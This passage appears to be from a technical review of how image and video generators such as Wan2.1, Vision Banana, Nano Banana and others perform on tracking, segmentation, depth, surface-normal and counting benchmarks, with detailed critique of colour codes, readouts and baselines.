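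On 30 videos from the TAP-Vid DAVIS benchmark, the method scored 42.2 out of 100. The score combines how accurately a method locates the point with how well it judges when the point is hidden. The best earlier method not trained for tracking scored 29.7, and the best tracker trained with labels scored 66.6. The correct answers were not used to choose among several generated videos. With the original high-resolution videos, the score rose to 48.6, but without the steering it was 22.0.

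Wan2.1 was good at following points that disappeared behind something and came back. Its judgments of whether a point was visible were correct 82.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the best of the trained trackers. Its errors included confusing the left and right sides of a body and leaving the dot in one place on the screen.

Tracking one point through 50 frames took about 30 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore used a video generator to help build a specialised tracker instead of replacing one. They labelled points in 1,000 videos with a smaller version of Wan2.1 and trained an ordinary tracker on the labels. The tracker scored 37.2, close to the smaller generator's 38.8, and ran orders of magnitude faster.

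### Newer generators and worked examples

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), whose co-authors include Wiedemer, tested newer generators on 100 tasks with five examples each. Fixed rules, rather than human or AI judges, scored the videos and gave partial credit. The perception tasks produced these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Perception, first 50 tasks | Perception, other 50 tasks |
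|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sora 2 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Runway Gen-4 Turbo | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 after training on the first type of task | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Each column covers only the perception tasks in that half of the benchmark. The pictures are simple computer-made scenes, which keeps the scoring exact but may put the generators at a disadvantage. Wiedemer and colleagues had found that Veo 3 often does better when an abstract problem looks like a realistic scene. In some failures, the generator changed more than the task required. When asked to delete one marked symbol, for example, Sora 2 also rearranged the others.

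Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to improve prompting by adding worked examples. They tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, two generators that accept several pictures or videos along with the instruction. In one test, the generators had to outline a chosen object in every frame of videos from the DAVIS dataset. Both made much smaller errors when the researchers added the correct mask for the first frame to the written prompt. With this mask, Seedance 2.5 was more accurate than Omni 1.1. Much of the improvement probably came from showing the generator which object to follow, which is hard to describe in words.

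Examples also helped with surface normals, where Veo 3 had failed to apply the colour code consistently. A single example conveyed most of the code, and both generators' errors fell substantially. Depth estimates improved less. Adding more examples did not always help, because the generators sometimes mixed parts of several into one answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues acknowledge that, more than a year after the Veo 3 study, the generators still do not rival models trained for these tasks.

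Further training has had a larger effect. In the table above, it raised Wan2.2's score from 0.42 to 0.78 on familiar types of perception task and from 0.34 to 0.55 on new ones. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) reports a video generator trained for several vision tasks, almost entirely on computer-generated data. The generator was more accurate than Lotus-2 at estimating surface normals, and at least matched Depth Anything 3 in tests of depth and camera position.

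## An image generator trained to answer vision tasks: Vision Banana

In April 2026, Gabeur and colleagues tuned Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, on vision tasks whose answers are pictures with fixed colour meanings, training that Veo 3 had lacked. The tuned model, Vision Banana, handles semantic, instance and referring segmentation, depth and surface normals with one set of weights, and a written instruction selects the task. The researchers reasoned that if a little of this training made the model match specialised ones without making it worse at generating images, it had probably learned most of what it needed from generating images.

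### Earlier models that drew their answers

The idea of answering vision tasks with pictures predates Vision Banana. *Images Speak in Images* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Painter. The user gives it one photograph with the correct answer picture and a second photograph without one, and Painter fills in the missing picture. For depth, it spreads distances from 0 to 10 metres evenly over the grey values from 0 to 255, so each step is about 4 centimetres. For the 150 classes of ADE20K, it writes the class number as three base-6 digits and multiplies each by 42 to get the red, green and blue values. Class 100 is 244 in base 6, so its colour is (84, 168, 168).

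Painter's depth error on NYUv2 was 0.288 metres, while the best specialised model in the comparison had an error of 0.330. Training on all the tasks together helped, since a version trained only on depth had an error of 0.327. But Painter was much worse than the specialised Mask2Former at panoptic segmentation on COCO, scoring 43.4 to Mask2Former's 57.8.

*InstructCV* (Gan, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaced the example pictures with written instructions and started from Stable Diffusion. It found that the wording of the training instructions matters a great deal. The mIoU of a version trained on a single fixed phrase for each task fell from 45.5 to 22.0 when the user asked it to "highlight" an object rather than "segment" it. A version trained on many paraphrases fell only from 42.8 to 40.2.

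InstructCV also attempted object detection by drawing a box on the photograph, and a program then recovered the box's coordinates. InstructCV sometimes drew a shape that wasn't a box. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, its AP on COCO was 49.1, compared with 60.6 for the detector DETR.

*DICEPTION* (2025) applied the same approach to more tasks, with results equal to or somewhat below those of specialised models. It gave each object a random colour. This worked well, although Wang and colleagues had found random colours hard to train with and had instead based each object's colour on its position.

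### Tuning on a mixture

Gan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion only on vision tasks. Gabeur and colleagues instead mixed a small share of vision examples into Nano Banana Pro's original training data, so that the model would continue training on image generation. They do not disclose the exact share, training schedule, image resolution or sampling settings, so Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had to choose their own when they tried to reproduce the method in *Open Vision Banana*.

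Google's in-house models labelled images from the web to make the segmentation examples. The depth and surface normal examples all came from computer-rendered scenes. Peng, one of the project's leaders, lists two public collections, HyperSim and TartanAir, alongside internal datasets in the slides *Vision Banana*. The training mixture contained no training images from the test benchmarks.

### From colours back to masks and directions

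For semantic segmentation, the prompt assigns each class a colour, written as a name, a hexadecimal code or three RGB values. The readout then gives each pixel the class with the nearest colour. If the prompt asks for roads in red (255, 0, 0) and pavements in yellow (255, 255, 0), a pixel that comes out as (250, 30, 10) counts as road, because it is about 32 units from red and 225 from yellow. On Cityscapes, the researchers used the same prompt for every photograph. It listed all 19 classes and their colours, including classes that were not in the picture.

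This does not work for instance segmentation, because nobody knows in advance how many colours the picture will need. The prompt therefore names one class and a background colour, and Vision Banana picks a different colour for each object. The program that recovers the masks has five steps:

1. It marks every pixel within 14 units of the background colour as background.
2. It starts from one remaining pixel and adds neighbouring pixels within 14 units of that pixel's colour, then repeats this for the pixels still left.
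3. It deletes any group that covers less than 0.02% of the image.
4. It shaves a one-pixel border off each group and deletes the group if less than a tenth of it survives. This removes the thin coloured halos that generators often draw between objects.
5. It joins separate groups of similar colour, such as the two halves of a person behind a lamp post, unless the box around both would be more than five times as large as their two boxes together.

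In a picture of a million pixels, the third step deletes anything smaller than 200 pixels, or about 14 by 14, which could include a distant pedestrian.

Surface normals need no invented code because a direction has three components and a colour has three channels. If x points right, y up and z towards the camera, then

R = 255 · (1 − x)/2,  G = 255 · (1 + y)/2,  B = 255 · (1 + z)/2

A wall that faces the camera has the direction (0, 0, 1) and is colored light blue, about (128, 128, 255). A floor, which faces up, is light green. Reversing the formulas converts the colors back into directions.

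### A colour code for distance

Metric depth is harder to encode, because distances have no upper limit and colours do. Gabeur and colleagues first compress the distance d, in metres, into a number u between 0 and 1:

u = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

At 4.1 metres, u is about 0.5, so half of the code covers objects closer than that. At 10 metres, u is 0.75. The researchers gave more of the code to short distances because errors there usually matter more, for example when a robot has to pick something up.

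The second step turns u into a colour. Colours form a cube whose three dimensions are red, green and blue. The code follows a path along seven edges of this cube, from black at distance zero to white at infinity, and only one channel changes on each edge. A distance of 10 metres lies a quarter of the way along the sixth edge, and all distances beyond about 16.5 metres lie on the seventh.

To read a depth map, a program moves each pixel's colour to the nearest point on the path, finds u, and computes

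d = 10 · ((1 − u)^(−1/2) − 1)

Moving the colour to the path also removes some errors. For example, on an edge where only green changes, a small error in red or blue doesn't affect the distance.

As Lin and colleagues point out, seven edges with 255 steps each give 1,785 steps, seven times as many as a grey scale. By the formula, one step is approximately (1 + d/10)³/357 metres wide. The last column below shows how many steps too far along the path a colour can be before the distance is 25% too large and fails the δ1 test.

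| True distance | u | Width of one colour step | Steps before the estimate is 25% too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.17 | 0.4 cm | 65 |
| 4.1 m | 0.50 | 0.8 cm | 118 |
| 10 m | 0.75 | 2.2 cm | 94 |
| 30 m | 0.94 | 18 cm | 32 |
| 80 m | 0.99 | 2.0 m | 7 |

Rounding is therefore not a problem even at 80 metres, where one step is about 2.6% of the distance. Inaccurate colours are more serious. The instance-mask program allows colours to drift by 14 units within one object, but at 80 metres a colour error of 8 units along the path is enough to fail the test.

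### Segmentation results

The table compares Vision Banana with the best model not trained on the benchmark's data and the best model trained on it. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Benchmark and measure | Vision Banana | Best without benchmark training | Best with benchmark training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
| RefCOCOg, referring segmentation, cIoU | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
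| ReasonSeg, reasoning segmentation, gIoU | 79.3 (with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 65.0 (LISA) |
| SA-Co/Gold, instance segmentation, cgF1 | 47.5 (with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama 3.2) |

Vision Banana beats the other models without benchmark training on all four benchmarks, though by less than half a point on RefCOCOg. On three of the four, a model trained on the right kind of data was 10 to 14 points better.

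Two of Vision Banana's four scores depend on a Gemini language model. On ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each indirect question into a description of the object, so Vision Banana did not have to infer that the dangerous thing in a kitchen is the stove. SAM 3 had the same help, so that comparison is fairly even, although Gemini could also correct SAM 3's masks, whereas Gemini and Vision Banana each ran only once per question. The other systems without benchmark training scored much lower. The project's web page, Google DeepMind's *Vision Banana*, lists 64.7 for the better of them, which uses GPT-4o.

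Using Gemini matters more on SA-Co/Gold. In most of the benchmark's 168,000 image-phrase pairs, the object is absent and the correct output is no mask. Gabeur and colleagues had not trained Vision Banana to return an empty picture, so they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite whether the object was visible and gave Vision Banana only the pairs for which the answer was yes.

The cgF1 score multiplies the quality of the masks (pmF1) by the accuracy of these yes-or-no answers (IL_MCC). With Gemini answering, Vision Banana had an IL_MCC of 0.84, while OWLv2 and another earlier model, DINO-X, answered for themselves and scored 0.57 and 0.38. On mask quality alone, DINO-X scored 55.2 and Vision Banana 56.0. If DINO-X had used the same Gemini filter and kept its mask score, its cgF1 would have been about 46, almost equal to Vision Banana's 47.5. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier models would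 benefit from such help. The large lead over OWLv2 in the table is therefore a poor measure of how much better Vision Banana outlines objects.

SAM 3 scored 54.1 without any language model, mostly because its masks were better (66.1 to Vision Banana's 56.0). The difference depended heavily on the type of picture. Vision Banana was slightly ahead on common objects from Wikipedia (62.3 to 60.9), close behind on food and drink (64.8 to 67.3), and far behind in crowded scenes (41.2 to 67.7).

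The paper's examples show some of the reasons. Vision Banana merged several post boxes into one object and missed some people in a crowd. When the phrase was "the crowd", it coloured the people separately instead of treating them as one group.

Some of the gap also comes from the labels. Gabeur and colleagues found that Vision Banana's masks were often slightly smaller and finer than the labeled masks, which annotators had made with SAM's help. The score averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so small differences matter. If the labeled mask is a 20-by-20-pixel square and the prediction is one pixel smaller on every side, the IoU is 324/400, or 0.81, and the prediction fails three of the ten thresholds. SAM 3 has an advantage because it trained on masks with the same biases.

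The researchers did not test object detection. A program could easily draw a box around each mask, but the boxes would lack the confidence values that average precision requires.

### Depth and surface normals

Gabeur and colleagues tested metric depth on six datasets. These are the δ1 scores, the share of pixels within 25% of the true distance:

| Dataset | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 | UniK3D |
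|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (rooms) | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| iBims-1 (rooms) | 0.934 | – | 0.919 |
| ETH3D (indoors and outdoors) | 0.935 | 0.917 | 0.687 |
| DIODE-Indoor (rooms) | 0.917 | 0.838 | 0.713 |
| KITTI (driving) | 0.915 | 0.953 | 0.812 |
| nuScenes (driving) | 0.643 | – | 0.840 |

On the four datasets with a score for Depth Anything 3, Vision Banana averages 0.929 and Depth Anything 3 averages 0.918. Without DIODE-Indoor, Depth Anything 3 leads by 0.944 to 0.933. Depth Anything 3 also has a slightly lower average relative error across all four datasets, at 9.6% against 10.0%. Overall, the two models are about equally accurate.

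Vision Banana achieved this with less information. Depth Anything 3 received the camera's intrinsics (its focal length and related values) for each test photograph. These help because a distant car seen through a zoom lens can look as large as a nearby one seen through a wide-angle lens. Vision Banana had no intrinsics in training or in use, so it estimated scale from the picture alone. It also never trained on real depth measurements.

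Over all six datasets, Vision Banana averaged 0.882 and UniK3D 0.823, even though Vision Banana was far behind on nuScenes. The average relative errors on nuScenes were closer, at 21.9% and 18.9%, so many of Vision Banana's distances probably missed the 25% limit by a small margin. Colour errors at long range may have contributed, since the code tolerates them least there. But they cannot fully explain the result, because Vision Banana did much better than UniK3D on KITTI, which also shows roads.

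Peng gives a more striking example under the heading "Super-Human Metric Depth Prediction". In a photograph from Monterey, California, Vision Banana estimated that one billboard was 68 metres away and another 123, a difference of 55 metres. Google Maps shows them 57 metres apart. At 123 metres, one colour step covers about 6.6 metres of depth, so such close agreement is partly luck.

For surface normals, Vision Banana had the lowest error averaged across three indoor datasets, at 15.5 degrees, ahead of Lotus-2 at 16.6. However, a specialised model had a lower mean error on each dataset. DSINE was better on NYUv2 (16.4 degrees vs. 17.8), StableNormal was marginally better on DIODE-Indoor (13.7 vs. 13.8), and Lotus-2 was better on ScanNet (14.2 vs. about 15.1). Each of these models did clearly worse on at least one other dataset. Vision Banana was more consistent, which is useful when the user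 doesn't know in advance what kind of room the pictures will show.

On Virtual KITTI 2, a dataset of computer-rendered outdoor street scenes, Vision Banana's error was 29.1 degrees, compared with 28.9 for Lotus-2, which had trained on that dataset.

### How much the model already knew

The tuning did not noticeably harm image generation. When people compared pictures that Vision Banana and Nano Banana Pro made from the same text, they preferred Vision Banana's 53.5% of the time. For edits of existing pictures, the figure was 47.8%. Two equally good models would each score about 50%. Gabeur and colleagues do not report how many comparisons they made, but with 200, chance alone would often produce differences this far from 50%.

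The Vision Banana paper concludes that Nano Banana Pro already understood scenes, and that the tuning mainly taught it to give its answers in a readable format. The paper compares this to the instruction tuning of language models.

Several results support this view. *Open Vision Banana* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Lin and colleagues' Vision Banana, reports that Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on ReasonSeg with the original questions before any tuning. Vision Banana learned depth only from rendered scenes but works on real photographs, so it must have contained some information about how the two correspond. It can also combine skills from different tasks. Its instance segmentation training did not include free-form descriptions, but when the prompt asked for crescent-shaped croissants, it coloured those and left out the others on the table.

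Earlier tests of the untuned model also suggest that format was part of the problem. Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, tested it on 14 low-level tasks, which concern the pixels of a picture more than the objects in it. Its results often looked better than those of specialised models but scored lower when compared with the correct picture, partly because it invented plausible detail. Vision Banana's training directly penalises pictures that look good but give wrong measurements.

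The evidence is weaker on how much the tuning itself taught the model. A small share of a very large training run can still be many examples, since 1% of a run with 100 million examples would be a million. The paper also gives few details about the in-house models that labelled the web pictures. If one of them was a specialised segmentation model, Vision Banana learned some of its skill from the kind of model it is supposed to replace. It could still take over that model's work for users, but Google would have needed the specialised model first.

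It is also unclear whether the earlier knowledge came from generating images. Google DeepMind's product page for these generators, *Nano Banana*, describes them as "built on Gemini", and Gemini models learn to understand text and images as well as to produce them. Vision Banana can tell a stretching cat from one cleaning itself, but it could have learned this from training to understand images or from training to generate them.

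A more direct test would tune a non-generative network such as DINOv3 on the same vision examples and compare the results. Gabeur and colleagues did not do this, but another Google DeepMind team later ran a similar comparison for video. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, the researchers fine-tuned three pretrained networks on the same 7,500 rendered videos and measured their depth estimates on three datasets:

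| Network | Pretraining | Weights | Relative error | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | Generating video from text | 1.3 billion | 12.2% | 85.8% |
| VideoMAE V2 | Filling in hidden parts of a video | 1 billion | 15.4% | 66.9% |
| V-JEPA | Predicting features of hidden parts | 0.6 billion | 28.1% | 52.2% |

The video generator was clearly the best of the three, but its network hardly learned the task when the researchers trained it from random weights. They suggest that the advantage came from learning to generate video, rather than from the amount of data or the size of the network. The experiment does not separate these causes, because the networks differed in size and had been trained on different videos before the fine-tuning. It also left out DINOv3.

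### Pictures with more than one right answer

Another reason to prefer generators, according to Gabeur and colleagues, is that they need no special training losses for ambiguous pictures. If a photograph could equally well show a real room with the back wall 4 metres away or a dollhouse with the wall at 0.4 metres, a network trained to minimise squared error does best by answering 2.2 metres. A generator learns which answers are possible and produces one, so it doesn't need an addition like SAM 3's multiple masks.

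The same property affects Vision Banana's masks. Gabeur and colleagues show examples in which SAM 3 blends two interpretations of a phrase into one poor mask, while Vision Banana's mask follows only one. Vision Banana's masks also never overlap, because each pixel has only one colour. This helps separate two neighbouring dogs, but a single picture can't show full masks for both a person and that person's shirt.

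Like Marigold, Vision Banana may give different answers from one run to the next. Gabeur and colleagues do not report how much its measurements vary. In the open version by Lin and colleagues, the overall scale of the depth map changed with the random noise the generator started from.

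## Twenty models on the same tests: ProbeGen

Gabeur and colleagues tuned Nano Banana Pro before they tested it, and published no scores for the untuned model. In September 2026, Di and colleagues released ProbeGen, which measures what image generators can do with a prompt alone. It compares 20 models, including generators, task-specific models and multimodal language models. The tests cover segmentation, relative depth and counting on 11 public benchmarks, with 500 random examples from each. Each generator gets one attempt per example.

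### Turning pictures into answers

ProbeGen has one fixed readout per task, with the same settings for every generator. For segmentation, the prompt asks for the target in pure white and everything else in pure black. Generators often add greys, so the readout has to choose a brightness τ that separates the target from the background. It uses Otsu's method, which picks the τ that maximises

w₀ · w₁ · (μ₀ − μ₁)²

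where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels darker and brighter than τ, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average brightness of each group. If a generator paints the background at about 20 and the object at about 110, a fixed cut-off of 128 gives an empty mask, but Otsu's method finds a cut-off between the two. The choice mattered little for Nano Banana 2, a 2026 image generator from Google. On 100 images from each of the six segmentation benchmarks, it averaged 68.8 gIoU with Otsu's method and 68.2 with the fixed cut-off.

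For depth, models are prompted to produce a greyscale image in which closer points are brighter. The readout then scales and shifts the pixel values to fit the true depths.

For counting, the generator has to put a small red dot on each object. The readout finds strongly red pixels, discards any that were already red in the original picture (such as a stop sign), and counts the remaining spots that are round and of a plausible size. A version that didn't check shape and size also counted red smears, and its average error was 38 objects instead of 5. Di and colleagues chose and tuned the readout on pictures from Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, the only generators that could do the task. The tuning gave these generators little advantage, since it lowered the error on held-out images only from 5.1 to 4.7.

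### Segmentation in photographs, paintings and manga

All scores below are gIoU. In the first two rows, the multimodal language model Qwen3-VL reads the request and sends short phrases to SAM 3. SAMTok is a version of Qwen3-VL trained to represent each mask as two words.

| Model | ReasonSeg | Paintings (DRAM) | Manga109 | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 + Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7 | 63.5 | 13.7 | 70.7 | 62.1 | 69.8 |
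| SAM 3 + Qwen3-VL-32B | 62.5 | 63.0 | 18.0 | 76.1 | 68.6 | 72.3 |
| SAMTok | 34.3 | 75.5 | 14.5 | 79.4 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 81.8 | 55.9 | 70.7 | 60.9 | 72.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 70.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 | 56.3 | 48.0 | 37.9 |
| Seedream-5.0 | 21.3 | 33.9 | 13.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 23.3 |
| Flux.2-dev | 21.8 | 49.9 | 9.2 | 31.1 | 21.1 | 30.9 |
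| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 25.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 | 30.9 | 21.8 | 32.0 |

Nano Banana 2 beat the best SAM 3 pipeline by 8 points on the indirect questions of ReasonSeg and by 37 points on manga. Task-specific systems led on the three RefCOCO benchmarks, which pair ordinary photographs with direct descriptions. SAMTok had trained on these benchmarks. The larger SAM 3 pipeline beat Nano Banana Pro by 5 points on RefCOCO and 8 on RefCOCO+, even though SAM 3 had not trained on them. Their scores on RefCOCOg are too close to tell which is better. If the IoU of single images has a standard deviation of about 40 points, an average over 500 images has a standard error of almost 2 points.

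Di and colleagues conclude that generators are often more robust than specialists under distribution shift. Their results support this mainly for Google's two models. GPT-Image-2 also beat the specialists on manga, but on paintings it only matched SAM 3 and scored well below SAMTok. The other three generators scored below every specialist on paintings, and none beat the best specialist on manga. Manga may also be a smaller shift for a generator than for SAM 3, because web images include many comics, but users benefit from the generators' breadth either way.

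### How strong the baselines were

Nano Banana's lead on ReasonSeg depends on a baseline that has scored much higher elsewhere. *Revisit to Segment* (2026) lists a gIoU of 70.2 on the ReasonSeg test set for SAM 3 with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, nearly ten points above ProbeGen's 60.7. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) lists a cIoU of 67.3 for the same pipeline, compared with 55.3 in ProbeGen. Sampling is unlikely to explain these gaps. ReasonSeg has only 200 validation and 779 test images, so ProbeGen's random 500 must include many of the same test images. ProbeGen shrinks every picture to 1,024 pixels on its long side, so the language model may have missed some detail.

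SAM 3 does better still with a stronger language model. Carion and colleagues report 74.0 on the test set with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *DGSeg* (2026), a model built for reasoning segmentation, reaches 67.3 with an older 7-billion-weight language model. Nano Banana 2, at 70.3, is therefore among the best systems but not clearly ahead of them. Its score is still strong for a single prompt, since the SAM 3 pipelines work in several steps.

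Success on ReasonSeg may also depend more on understanding the question than on generating pictures. Hamdi's method has Gemini 3.7 Flash write the coordinates of a curve around the object, look at the result and correct it. The method uses neither an image generator nor a segmentation model, yet its cIoU is 71.5 on the validation set and 65.8 on the test set. Nano Banana 2 scored 68.0 in ProbeGen.

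Di and colleagues tested no models adapted to paintings or manga. Cohen, Newman and Shamir created the DRAM benchmark in *Semantic Segmentation in Art Paintings* (2022) to test models adapted to paintings, which learn from labelled photographs and unlabelled paintings. *Unconstrained Text Detection in Manga* (2020) found that training on manga greatly improved text segmentation. SAM 3 more than doubled its average precision on specialised image collections after ten-shot fine-tuning. ProbeGen therefore shows which models handle unfamiliar drawings without further training. A publisher with some labelled pages might do much better with an adapted specialist model than the score of 18.0 suggests.

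The result for paintings is also less one-sided than that for manga. SAMTok trailed Nano Banana 2 by 7 points on gIoU but by less than 3 points on cIoU (76.5 to 79.1).

### Depth

The depth scores are relative errors (AbsRel) in per cent, so lower is better:

| Model | NYUv2 | DIODE | ScanNet | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 4.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| Lotus-2 | 4.6 | 18.5 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
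| Marigold | 6.0 | 20.1 | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 5.6 | 17.1 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 11.2 | 29.7 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 12.3 | 34.9 | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 11.9 | 18.3 |
| Seedream-4.5 | 13.1 | 23.2 | 11.8 | 23.4 |

Apart from Qwen-Edit-2511, the generators had much larger errors than the specialists. On NYUv2, Nano Banana 2's error was almost three times that of Depth Anything V2. Vision Banana had an error of 8.1% on NYUv2 for metric depth, without any fitting to the true values. Tuning evidently improved Nano Banana Pro's depth estimates considerably.

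Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, tested the same 2511 release of Qwen's editor on NYUv2 and found an error of 17.6%, three times ProbeGen's figure. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision*, suggest that the fitting method is a likely reason. Their error for a Qwen editor on NYUv2 was 15.6% when they fitted its grey values to depth, but 8.6% when they fitted them to inverse depth (one divided by the distance). On KITTI, the errors were 32.9% and 9.3%.

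The choice matters because many depth pictures use brightness to show inverse depth. Suppose three points are 2, 4 and 8 metres away, and a generator gives them brightness values exactly proportional to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Fitting these values to inverse depth gives no error. The best straight-line fit to depth places the points at about 1.6, 5.3 and 7.1 metres, an average error of 21%, even though the picture is perfect.

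ProbeGen's published formula fits depth, but its 8.9% error for Qwen-Edit-2511 on KITTI is much closer to the inverse-depth result of Yang and colleagues. ProbeGen may have used inverse depth in practice, though different prompts and generation settings could also have affected the result. Either way, scores from the three papers can't be compared directly.

### Counting

The counting test used pictures from PixMo-Points, some of them very crowded. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of objects by which a model's count is wrong. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

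| Model | Type | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Multimodal language model | 4.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multimodal language model | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Image generator | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Image generator | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Image generator | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| CountGD++ | Specialist | 16.7 | 46.7 |

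Gemini had the lowest average error, but the generators had the lowest RMSE. Di and colleagues take this to mean that language models occasionally miscount crowded scenes by a lot, while drawing a dot on each object keeps the errors smaller. However, the RMSE ranking could depend on a few images. With 500 images, one count that is off by 530 would produce an RMSE of 23.7 even if every other count were perfect.

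Two dots on neighbouring objects can merge into one, and an aisle of red packaging can cause errors in the readout. But unlike a bare number, dots show the user which objects the model counted.

CountGD++ was the only specialist in this test, and Di and colleagues attribute its errors to types of object that were rare in its training. Carion and colleagues found that SAM 3 had average errors of 0.12 and 0.21 on two other counting benchmarks, compared with 0.24 and 0.38 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those benchmarks are evidently much easier, and SAM 3 cannot return more than 200 objects, so it might do worse on the most crowded PixMo pictures. But one specialist's poor result is not enough evidence that language models count better than specialists in general.

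### Why generators differ so much

Di and colleagues explain the wide range of scores by noting that a generator has to find the right target, keep its output aligned with the original picture, and follow the requested format. Failing at any one of these ruins the result.

The stronger generators are good at finding the target. In one example, the benchmark's label marks the wrong apple, and Nano Banana 2 outlines the one that fits the description.

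Alignment is harder because a generator draws a new picture instead of marking the original. OpenAI's earlier GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 produced the right kind of output but moved objects or invented details, such as new designs on bottle caps, so Di and colleagues left them out of the results. A slight shift matters more for small objects. If a square mask 40 pixels wide moves 10 pixels sideways, its IoU falls to 0.60, while a mask 200 pixels wide still scores 0.90 after the same shift.

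GPT-Image-2 also redraws the whole picture when it adds dots for counting. It beat both Nano Banana models at depth and came close to them at counting, but was far behind on masks. Poor alignment may explain these uneven results, because moving every dot slightly does not change a count, and depth changes little between most neighbouring pixels.

ByteDance's Seedream models often failed on format, returning a restyled or nearly unchanged copy of the photograph. Seedream-4.5 could draw depth maps but not usable masks or dots. Seedream-5.0 drew poor masks and failed at the other two tasks. Four open models (BAGEL, OmniGen2, Lance and UNO) failed at every task and mostly changed only the colours or contrast. The first three combine image understanding with image generation, so a model with both abilities cannot always be prompted to use them together.

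Clearer prompts helped the weaker models. On 100 RefCOCOg images, Seedream-5.0 scored 8.0 gIoU when the prompt only asked it to segment the target, and 40.1 when the prompt also specified white and black. The same change raised GPT-Image-2's score from 24.6 to 52.5. But in the main test of 500 images, the two models scored 23.3 and 37.9 with the same longer prompt. Such large differences between the two tests would rarely arise by chance, so the models' scores are rough estimates at best.

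The output format a prompt requests can matter as well as its wording. Yang and colleagues asked a Qwen editor to paint the target red and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged, then used the changed area as the mask. The editor's masks had a mean IoU of 45.3 on RefCOCOg, compared with 32.0 for Qwen-Edit-2511's black-and-white masks in ProbeGen. The two tests used different images and settings, but painting one object red is also closer to the ordinary edits these models learn to make.

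RefCOCO's descriptions always refer to something in the picture, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell when an object is absent. Yang and colleagues tested the Qwen editor on part of SA-Co/Gold, where the object is often absent, and it tended to paint a mask anyway. Its score for telling present objects from absent ones (IL_MCC) was 0.04, barely better than guessing, while SAM 3 scored 0.76.

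### Surface normals

Di and colleagues also tried surface normals and concluded that none of their generators could estimate them reliably from a prompt. Some pictures looked plausible, but the surface directions they showed were wrong. The team suggests that the models did not follow the colour code or had been trained on too few examples of the task.

Liu and colleagues got much better results by correcting for mixed-up axes. They tried all 48 ways of swapping and reversing the three axes on five images, then applied the best one to the whole test set. On NYUv2, the mean error was 20.5 degrees for Qwen-Edit-2511, which ProbeGen had also tested, and 17.7 degrees for another open editor, FireRed-Image-Edit. Vision Banana's mean error is 17.8 degrees, but its median error is lower than FireRed's (8.9 degrees against 11.1).

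Reversing one axis can turn every floor into a ceiling, an error of 180 degrees, even if the generator got the room's geometry right. The correction uses the true answers for five images, but it cannot make a bad picture accurate. A third editor, LongCat-Image-Edit, still had an error of 67.9 degrees after it. For at least two open editors, then, much of the difficulty with surface normals came from the format.

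### What the generators had already seen

Qwen-Edit-2511's good depth scores probably owe much to training on depth. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists depth estimation among the tasks in the model's multi-task training. It also describes a version fine-tuned separately for depth, with the specialised model Depth Pro as its teacher. That version had errors of 5.5% on NYUv2 and 7.8% on KITTI, and Qwen-Edit-2511 came close to both with only a prompt. The report predates the 2511 release, so it doesn't establish exactly what that release was trained on, but it casts doubt on the statements by Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues that Qwen's editor had no training in depth estimation.

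Di and colleagues included manga and paintings partly because the training data of the proprietary generators are secret. A generator may have been trained on many such pictures, but masks for them are rare and would make up at most a tiny part of its training data. Nano Banana 2 is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, although both benchmarks are public.

The tests cannot rule out that Google trained Nano Banana on masks for ordinary photographs. Carion and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 can output masks, so Google has taught at least one related model to segment. If Nano Banana had similar training, its manga score would be impressive zero-shot transfer, but it would not show that segmentation emerges from learning to generate images.

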